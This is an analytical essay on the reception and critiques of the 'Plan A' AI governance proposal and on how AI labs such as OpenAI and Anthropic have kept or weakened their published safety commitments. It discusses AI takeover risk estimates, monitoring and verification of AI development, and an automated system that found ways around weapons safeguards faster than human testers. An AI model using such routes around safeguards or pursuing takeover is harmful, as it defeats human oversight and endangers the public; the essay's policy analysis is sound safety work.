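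In Plan A, AI reaches the level of top human experts in every field by 2035, and governments pause development there. They keep the AIs in guarded data centres and put huge numbers of them to work on alignment. Around 2040, once regulators trust the AIs enough, they loosen the limits and superintelligence follows. In the meantime, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032, most people lose their jobs, and fees on chips and robots pay for a dividend to every American adult.

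The authors also describe what the president could do instead. Plan D is to race at nearly full speed. Under Plan C, the leading American company spends a few months of its lead on safety. Plan C+, a variant, adds domestic regulation. Plan B lengthens the American lead by sabotaging Chinese AI, with cyberattacks or even missiles. Plan S stops the development of more capable AI indefinitely. Lifland compared the plans in a supplement, and Hamamoto reproduces his estimates. The last column gives the range of odds from five of the authors.

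| Plan | Time from AI that automates coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: verified slowdown** | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| **B: sabotage China** | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| **C+: domestic regulation** | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| **C: spend the lead on safety** | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| **D: race** | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

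All five considered Plan D the most likely. Rodriguez and Cox give slightly higher odds for *Plan A*, 5–20%, perhaps because they count anything similar to it. They also report Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan, which he compared to playing Russian roulette with everyone. In Lifland's supplement, the authors' estimates of the risk of an AI takeover under *Plan A* range from 19% to 30%.

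Publishing a plan that will probably never be carried out can still make sense. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to *Plan A* would cut the overall risk of an AI takeover by almost half a point. But the benefit depends heavily on whose figures one uses. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of takeover under Plan C at about 70%, while their co-author Ryan Greenblatt put it at about 20%. If he had comparable versions of the plans in mind, *Plan A* would hardly lower that risk by his estimate, and he would need other reasons to prefer it, such as spreading power more widely.

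### Disputes about the premise and the politics

Some critics rejected the plan's premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the plan so implausible that he did not know where to begin. As quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he saw a chasm between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like himself who don't. More detail about inspections could not have persuaded him, because all of it depends on the premise he rejects.

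Even people who engaged with the plan's details criticized its forecasts of economic growth. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubted that an economy could realistically grow by 50% in one year, and thought even 50% over five years, or about 8% a year, would be extraordinary for a rich country. Mowshowitz answered that slower growth would not change the main recommendations much. He is right about chip tracking and the pause. But Alexander's case for the plan relies on a surplus big enough to satisfy everyone, so slower growth would give countries less reason to stay in the deal.

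Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, did not know whether to believe the premise, and suggested that people who disagree about it agree now on a list of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25%. If enough of these happened within a set time, sceptics would become more open to a slowdown. If not, the worriers would have to make concessions. Mowshowitz liked the idea but questioned whether anyone would keep such a promise, since people have ignored many red lines before. A plan could at least record the list, so that nobody could later deny having agreed to it.

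Other critics accepted the plan's premise but doubted that it was politically feasible. One thought that China might accept equality with the United States in AI but never a deal that kept it behind. According to Davidson's Forethought essay *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the deal would reduce America's share of the world's AI computing power from 80% to 35% by 2040 and raise China's from 8% to 20%. This would be a hard bargain to strike, because China would still be behind despite its large gain and the United States would give up most of its dominance.

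In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader asked why the American government would leave such dangerous technology in private hands. The reader argued that the government already had the legal power to take over AI companies, and that a candidate who promised to do so could win more support than one who proposed a complicated treaty. Another critic couldn't imagine Canadian voters welcoming thousands of Chinese data centres, particularly if the argument for putting them there was that America could easily invade Canada.

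Kokotajlo defended the plan by arguing that it is still good to recommend what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. This is reasonable for an author who wants to show what is worth aiming for, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide what to do next month. The plan's events before the 2029 deal offered that official little guidance.

Ngo's essay "Selective Optimism" criticised the plan's story form. In the story, the United States behaves wisely because the authors decided that it would, while other countries are supposed to behave realistically. Readers struggled to tell which events the authors recommended, predicted or merely hoped for. Larsen pointed to a supplement that sorts the assumptions, but few readers of a 90-page story will also open a supplement, so a label beside each event would have worked better.

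Ngo also thought that the plan reinforced the idea of a race with China. He would have preferred to argue that nobody can win a race to build something they cannot control. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo might be right. The authors had used the idea of a race because policymakers in Washington already thought that way.

### Surveillance, secret projects and "dry tinder"

The technologist Ramez Naam accepted that the authors wanted to prevent authoritarianism but called their proposals "profoundly authoritarian", and said the proposals violated at least the spirit of constitutional protections for speech and privacy. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, worried that inspectors and devices monitoring data centres would give governments tools for repression. He thought the authors had designed their checks to catch countries that break the deal and had barely considered governments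 that abuse it.

In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), Larsen and a colleague argued that the American government can already look inside data centres if it wants to, and can cut off a company's revenue with export controls. The monitoring they propose would let the public and foreign governments see what Washington can see today. The reply shows that the plan would make some existing powers easier to watch. It is less convincing about new powers, because a government that rarely uses a power gains a lot once it has the equipment and trained staff to use it every day.

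Buterin praised *Plan A* as friendly to open source because it requires companies to publish their algorithms. Krier called that description misleading because the plan would ban the release of model weights. The plan does include both provisions, so a small company could learn how the best models work but could not download one and run it on its own machines.

A secret project would also have the published algorithms, along with any chips the inspectors missed. According to Alexander, the team calculated that a country hiding 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* accepts that the system would make cheating visible and burdensome, but says a person must still decide whether an anomaly is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project. The plan should therefore state who makes that decision and how quickly.

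Davidson's criticism goes deeper because he accepts the premise and most of the plan. He objects that the world keeps building data centres while the deal holds back software. He compares the data centres to a city's flammable defences against a fire, "dry tinder" that would make the fire spread faster if it got in. In the plan's scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

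Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower figure of about three times faster for each tenfold increase. That would give officials about 40 days in 2033, but still only four and a half days in 2040, to notice the cheating, agree on what it meant and destroy the data centres.

A country that caught the other cheating might also decide not to strike, although the plan depends on its doing so. Under nuclear deterrence, America does not strike Russia because Russia would strike back. By the same logic, China would hesitate to destroy American data centres, even after catching America cheating, because America would retaliate against China's. Forethought's essay adds that the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would be most of the physical economy by the 2030s, or the cheater could quickly rebuild.

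Davidson suggested that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres of a country that broke the deal, without waiting for human approval. This would remove human hesitation, but a single false alarm could wreck the world economy. He leaned towards the reverse of *Plan A*, which is to stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. Governments could easily add chips later if this went badly, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. However, better software can leak to secret projects and may produce models whose reasoning people cannot read. He was unsure which approach was safer overall, and thought the authors were too.

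### Shutting down instead

Nate Soares of MIRI called *Plan A* the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted it would work. He thought people and AIs working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. In his view, the honest answer might be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and he doubted people would listen to it. He had some hope that *Plan A* would produce enough evidence to persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S.

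*AI 2040: Plan A* is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might be the better plan. It still recommends Plan A because it expects even a well-run halt under Plan S to collapse within a decade or so, with less safety research done in the meantime. In September 2026, a commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* argued that Plan S was simpler than Plan A, with fewer points of failure and more political momentum.

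Much of this disagreement is about how long a deal can last. Alexander cites the START treaties between Washington and Moscow, which limited nuclear weapons for a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely survived two years. *Plan A* needs its deal to last about eleven years, from 2029 to 2040, so it could fail for the same reason as Plan S. It would at least have produced several years of alignment research before failing, but it would also have left much more of the means for rapid AI development.

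Plan S, as written, has the same problem. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out that it lets chip factories keep expanding during the halt. If the halt ended after several decades of better and cheaper chips, the race that followed would be much faster than one today. The commenter would instead reduce the number of chips and ban research into more efficient ones. This would fix a serious flaw without changing the plan's basic idea.

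Hendrycks complained about missing credit in the same discussion. He considered mutually assured compute destruction a special case of the deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and said he had told the team so before publication. He wrote that the omission "would constitute plagiarism in any other context". The two schemes differ, since *Plan A* has both sides agree in advance to make their data centres easy to destroy. But they are similar enough that *Plan A* should have cited the earlier one, at least so readers could find the existing arguments for and against it.

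### What the authors changed

The biggest change was to the order of events. In the story, nothing important happens until the United States and China make a deal. Kokotajlo came to regret this and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which rely heavily on American progress.

Hamamoto describes the tentative proposals for domestic rules that the team published on 5 August. One would temporarily stop companies from improving the most capable models, including those they use only internally. Another would make companies devote minimum shares of their computing power to serving customers and to safety research. The team also suggested allowing only older models to automate AI research, and having outside assessors enforce a maximum level of risk. The team considered all of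 these proposals less polished than *Plan A* and left the story in its original order.

The team also made smaller corrections and kept a public log of them that ran to 23 September. In their reply to Krier, they admitted they didn't love their proposed tax on AI persuasion and asked someone to find a better idea. They later softened that reply and withdrew two of its claims. One author wished the team had thought harder about how to make AIs wise enough to handle philosophical questions. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, an author invited a critic to propose a better international structure and offered to adopt it if it worked.

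Within a month of publication, after the July breach at OpenAI, Kokotajlo also raised his estimate for *Plan A* from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* encouraged him too. He changed both estimates in response to events, so the changes provide little evidence about whether publishing the plan made it more likely.

### What publication achieved

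Publishing the plan was most useful for finding errors. Readers caught small ones, such as a footnote in which the world economy grew by "200x orders of magnitude" when the authors meant 200 times. They also found large ones, including the growing chip supply in Plan S and the lack of early domestic regulation. The most useful criticism came from readers who accepted enough of the premise to ask what would happen next. Lee's objection may turn out to be more important than any of these criticisms, but it didn't identify anything the authors could fix.

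It did less to prompt rival plans, even though Alexander had presented *Plan A* as a minimum that other proposals should have to beat. Critics offered variations and starting points. Davidson sketched an alternative, and Buterin sketched a procedure for agreeing on triggers. Another critic, Bleys Goodson, began looking for a less authoritarian route but acknowledged that he did not have one yet. The *Lawfare* interviewer, who teaches law, promised to have his students test their own ideas in the same way.

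Most people heard about the plan through summaries. An Axios reporter described it as advice to "slow everything down". Mowshowitz thought this was technically accurate but easy to misunderstand, since the economy still doubles about once a year in the slow version. The economist Maxwell Tabarrok then attacked the idea of pausing AI while people work out what to do. Larsen asked whether he had read the scenario, which recommends moving quickly to AI as capable as top experts and pausing only then. The team added its own one-page summary for policymakers on 9 September, two months after the headlines, though it would have been more useful on the first day.

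The clearest sign of official interest up to December 2026 was Kokotajlo's testimony on 30 September before a US Senate subcommittee that deals with disaster management. He asked for far more transparency from AI companies, and for them to cut the share of computing power they spend on AI research from around half to something like 10%. The United States could do both without China, and the published story had neglected domestic measures of this kind. An invitation to testify is a long way from adopting the plan, and his forecast made the delay look dangerous. He told the subcommittee there was about a 50% chance that AI would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028, before the deal in his own story would begin.

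Alexander might say that it is too early to judge. He wrote that the AI Futures Project released the plan in the spirit of Milton Friedman's remark that real change happens only in a crisis, and that the future then belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. On that view, the plan could sit unused for years and still have been worth writing. The project would have to keep it up to date, because a plan that starts in 2029 will be of little use in a crisis that comes before then.

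None of this tests joint writing very well. Davidson and Hendrycks both raised their main objections before publication, then repeated them in public because Larsen's team controlled the text. If the plan had been jointly written, Davidson could have insisted on printing his version beside the official one, with the evidence that would decide between them, and Hendrycks could have added the missing reference himself. But a group that included Soares, Krier and Naam might never have agreed on a first page, leaving the critics with no plan to improve.

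## Getting the plan followed and keeping it current

Nobody has adopted *Plan A* yet, so nobody knows whether governments would stick to it. More is known about how well AI developers have kept to the plans they have published for themselves since 2023. Each developer wrote its plan alone and was free to promise only what suited it, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have both dropped or weakened some of their most important promises.

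### OpenAI's promises

In "Planning for AGI and beyond", published in February 2023, OpenAI said that a cap on shareholders' returns gave it less reason to take a catastrophic risk for profit, and that the nonprofit governing it could override its commercial interests. It also thought developers should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and said it would give details later that year.

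Two later promises were more specific. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team, which had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI aimed to build an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but might completely fail to meet these goals.

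| Promise | What happened | Could outsiders tell? |
|---|---|---|
| **Cap on shareholders' returns** | OpenAI replaced it with ordinary shares in October 2025 | Yes, because the company announced it and two state attorneys general reviewed it |
| **Control by the nonprofit** | OpenAI proposed to end it in December 2024 and backed down in May 2025. The nonprofit still appoints the board, but owns only about a quarter of the company | Yes, before the change took effect |
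| **Independent audits before release** | Outside groups have tested many models, on terms that OpenAI negotiates with them | Partly. Critics noticed when GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 without a safety report |
| **A fifth of computing power for alignment** | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. *Fortune* reported that it never received the promised share | Only after insiders spoke out |
| **Automated research intern, then researcher** | The first date has passed and the second has not | Hardly, because OpenAI did not define a test that an intern would have to pass |

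Publication helped most in keeping OpenAI under its nonprofit's control. When the company proposed ending that control, former employees and other critics could quote its own words against it. They also had powerful allies in the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have legal authority over charities. OpenAI said it changed course after talking to both offices. Embarrassment alone probably would not have been enough, since the company dropped its profit cap even though it had advertised the cap just as publicly.

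The computing pledge was weaker than it sounded. It covered a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so if the company's computing power grew tenfold over the four years, the team's share would shrink to 2%. OpenAI also published no accounts of how it used its computers, so outsiders learned of the problem only when Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. A plan that promises resources should specify the amount, the total it is a share of, and who will publish the figure each year.

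### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its central commitment was not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risk acceptably low. In 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to deploy a model with dangerous capabilities only once the matching safeguards were in place.

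Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, because if a careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

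Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close rivals can make such an argument, it will wait until it is at least as safe as they are. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. This is probably the most dangerous case, and it is also likely, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but a rival cannot rely on that.

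Because the policy was public, people who read its footnotes could have seen the change coming. *I read every major AI lab's safety plan*, a forum post apparently from late 2024, pointed out a footnote on page 12 that let Anthropic set its safeguards aside if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without safeguards of its own. The post called this a "get-out-of-RSP-free card", though it credited Anthropic with admitting what OpenAI and Google DeepMind left unsaid.

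*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. It also raised the concern that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. An unconditional promise that a company breaks at the critical moment is worse than no promise, because governments may have relied on it.

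Outsiders can rarely see smaller lapses unless the company reports them. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed one set of tests to show the safety margin its policy required. Anthropic (2026) keeps this account on its policy page, along with its conclusion that the lapses posed minimal risk. The company deserves credit for publishing the account, but it responded partly by loosening the rules, for instance by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

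### A public roadmap with dates

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. Anthropic describes these as public goals that it will openly grade itself on, not as hard commitments. It hopes that publishing them will force its departments to work together. By 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) had logged 12 changes to the list. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports outcomes for the older goals.

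| Goal | Original date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal report on keeping customers' data** to detect misuse | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March. The company later decided not to set a follow-up goal |
| **First study of extreme security**, such as isolated networks | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| **Proposals for policymakers** | 1 July 2026 | On 8 July, Anthropic declared that its Advanced AI Framework met the goal |
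| **Checks that training and behaviour match Claude's constitution**, its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
| **Automated search for ways around its weapons safeguards** that beats human testers | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

The automated search has the clearest result. Anthropic compared its system with people who had competed for rewards by finding ways around the safeguards. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. Anthropic had defined the test for success in February, so readers could check the result against it.

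The other outcomes are harder to judge. Anthropic had said it would try not to make goals less ambitious merely because it couldn't achieve them. Ten days before the security study was due, the company postponed it, saying it wanted the same people to work on more ordinary security first. That may well have been the safer choice, but an outsider cannot tell whether the company changed its priorities or failed to deliver.

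Anthropic also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the constitution, because the checks had found nothing that its existing reviews missed. This could mean the data was fine or the checks were poor. Planting a few bad examples in the data and seeing whether the checks caught them would help show which.

### Independent scores

Companies that grade themselves can choose generous criteria, so some researchers have graded them instead. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

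The scores depend on what companies disclosed, so a company could guard its weights well and still get zero if it never described how. They also depend on which promises were counted. OpenAI's pledge of computing power for alignment was not on the White House list, so breaking it did not lower the company's high score.

Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria from other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices already in use would have scored only 52%. The scores measure the quality of the companies' commitments, not whether the companies kept them.

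The forum post on labs' safety plans shows why compliance is hard to score. Its author wanted statements that named a test, the score that would trigger a response, and the response itself. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contained few of these, and the author called the frameworks plans to make a plan. Anthropic now promises to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures made anyone safer.

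### What can make people follow a plan

Reputation is the weakest means of enforcement, though it has some effect. Customers, recruits and journalists can punish a company for breaking its word, but only if they notice and have a better alternative. When every leading company weakens its promises at about the same time, no company stands out as the one to avoid. The "morally binding" White House accord also relies on reputation.

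Company charters can go further by specifying who has the power to object. During the 2025 restructuring, the attorneys general got OpenAI to agree that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that can choose board members. It can also demand an external review of the company's risk reports and has to approve the reviewers, but the board only has to consult it on changes to the policy itself.

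Contracts work best when one side loses money if the other breaks them. Parts of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI, so under terms they announced in October 2025, an independent panel would have to confirm any such claim by OpenAI. A cloud provider could similarly make a developer's access to chips depend on passing the plan's inspections. Contracts between rival developers are riskier, as the antitrust suit over their calls to slow down suggests.

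Investors in the United States can also sue a company over materially false statements in the documents it files before selling shares. If a company describes its safety thresholds in those documents, its lawyers have a strong reason to make sure the description is accurate.

Laws can make a voluntary framework mandatory. GovAI notes that 11 other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and that these frameworks became a basis for regulation in California and elsewhere.

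| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Publish and follow a framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
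| **EU AI Act** | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models. The Code of Practice calls for a safety framework | Duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. A European fine of 3% would cost it $600 million, or 11 days of revenue. SB 53 probably has more effect through its other provisions, which protect employees who report dangers and prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

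An early dispute under SB 53 showed how publication and law can work together. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but accepted that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could cite a specific clause because the framework was public, and the law made the complaint harder for OpenAI to ignore.

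These laws also give companies a reason to promise less, because a specific commitment such as "we will test every model for 30 days" is easier to break, and so carries more legal risk, than "we will test models appropriately." SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A jointly written plan could help if lawmakers made its specific duties the legal minimum, so that no company could avoid them by keeping its own commitments vague.

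Congress might override the state laws. In October 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would displace so much state law. In November, Amodei published an outline for federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The outline is not binding, so for now a plan would do better to rely on the state and European laws.

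No treaty yet limits how countries train advanced AI. The closest step so far is a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in the same essay. Enforcing a treaty would depend mostly on how the other parties reacted to a violation, since no court can easily fine a great power. A treaty can at least slow withdrawal, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does by requiring three months' notice, which gives the other parties time to respond.

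### How quickly a threshold went out of date

A plan that people follow faithfully can still do harm if its assumptions are out of date. Anthropic's threshold for AI that does AI research shows how quickly assumptions can become outdated.

On 31 March 2025, version 2.1 of the policy split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one when it could dramatically speed up AI progress. The policy assumed that Anthropic could tell from its tests whether a model was safely below each level.

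That assumption lasted less than a year. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was still below the lower level, but said that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Version 3.0 replaced both levels two weeks later. Anthropic reworded the new threshold in April and again in July.

Under the July wording, one way to meet the threshold is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, or for Anthropic to expect them to, with automation as a plausible main cause. Twice the normal rate means two years' progress in one. If developers normally become nine times more effective in a year, counting both computing power and better algorithms, they would have to become 81 times more effective in that year.

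According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told the American securities regulator on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Fewer than 20 months had passed since version 2.1. Three weeks earlier, the roadmap had still described this kind of automation as plausible "as soon as early 2027".

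Anthropic had expected to finish most of its roadmap goals by that point. But its system for monitoring all critical internal AI development is not due until 1 January 2027, and its broad security upgrade is not due until July. The dates looked reasonable when the company chose them, but it would have been safer to tie them to the threshold, so that work on dangerous models had to wait for the safeguards.

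It is also unclear what the announcement obliges Anthropic to do. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. The day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner observes that this statement and the announcement can both be true, since the statement is about a single model and the announcement is about the company's research as a whole. Anthropic could therefore have met the threshold without being required to get a review. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports anyway, but a plan should still state what follows from each way of meeting a trigger.

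### A procedure for revising the plan

Emergency planners can revise their documents slowly. FEMA published the third and fourth editions of the National Response Framework three years apart, while Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. An AGI plan needs to change nearly as fast as Anthropic's policy without letting people drop promises that become inconvenient. The rules below are one way to do this, and their numbers are suggestions.

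| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Editor** | One named person, whom no developer employs, publishes every version and answers questions about it. The editor can correct errors but cannot change a duty alone. |
| **Change log** | Each entry gives the old wording, the new wording, the reason, who asked for the change, and whether it makes the plan stricter or looser. |
| **Regular review** | The parties review the whole plan every six months. |
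| **Early review** | A review starts within 14 days if a serious incident occurs, a developer meets a capability threshold, or one of the plan's stated assumptions fails. |
| **Stricter changes** | These take effect at once. |
| **Looser changes** | These take effect after 90 days. If the duty comes due in that time, the old wording applies. |
| **Lapse** | The plan expires after 12 months unless the parties renew it. |

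Anthropic's policy already has some of these parts. A named Responsible Scaling Officer oversees it, and the company publishes the exact differences between most versions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the policy changes since the previous report. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the changes, and the company only has to publish them by the day they take effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object.

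A six-month interval may also be too long. If AI progress doubles in speed, six months will bring as much change as a year does now. The developers' older frameworks scheduled tests by growth in a model's effective computing power as well as by the calendar. OpenAI planned to test again after a twofold increase, Anthropic after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one. A plan could likewise require a review after six months or after a set increase in effective computing power, whichever came first.

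The 90-day rule for changes that loosen requirements would cause the most arguments. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard, which no longer required it to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual skill and access. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. With a 90-day delay, the change would have taken effect on 12 August, so Anthropic would have had to meet the stricter standard or postpone the launch.

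Anthropic made the change because it thought the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, which a few dishonest employees could hardly affect. If that is right, a three-month delay would have cost the company a lot and made people little safer. But a company under commercial pressure could offer an equally good argument for almost any late change, and readers would have no time to check it. As a compromise, an independent reviewer with nothing to gain from the launch could publish their reasons and then waive the 90-day wait.

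When the plan expires, its permissions should end but its restrictions should stay in force. If every duty ended on that date, a developer that disliked the plan could escape its duties by refusing to renew it. Suppose the plan lets developers use their newest models for AI research as long as outside evaluators are present. After the expiry date, developers would lose that permission until they agreed on a new plan, which would give them a strong reason to negotiate one. No voluntary plan could enforce this, so it would have to be part of a law or contract.

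### A scorecard for two plans

The two measures of success in *The plan experiment* can be split into four questions, each worth up to two points. The scores below are for OpenAI's 2023 plan and for Anthropic's policy and roadmap, scored together.

| Question | OpenAI's 2023 plan | Anthropic's policy and roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| **Did many people's views go into it?** | 1. Altman asked some outsiders to comment on a draft | 1. Readers' comments led to two clarifications in April 2026 |
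| **Are people happy with how it represents them?** | 0. A critic who commented in detail found that Altman had reworded passages without engaging much with the arguments | 1. GovAI welcomed the honesty of the 2026 rewrite but worried about its effect on other companies |
| **Do people refer to it?** | 1. Critics quote it, mostly to show what OpenAI once promised | 2. Other companies copied it, and lawmakers built on the same idea |
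| **Do the people it binds follow it?** | 1. The nonprofit kept control in a weaker form, but the profit cap is gone | 1. The company has met several of its dates, but dropped its central promise |
| **Total out of 8** | **3** | **5** |

Another judge could easily move either total by a point or two. The last row's score would vary most, because it depends on which version of the plan the judge uses. Anthropic would deserve close to full marks if measured only against its current text, which no longer contains the promise it dropped. Judges should score a developer against the original wording of each promise. They can still give credit for a change if the developer announced it well before the promise came due and explained why the new wording was safer.

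Both plans do poorly on the first two questions, because each company listened to a few outsiders and kept control of the text. A jointly written plan should easily do better on those two, but it would have to avoid losing points on the last question. The contributors should answer the second question, preferably in a private survey, since the drafters are likely to overestimate how well they have represented everyone.
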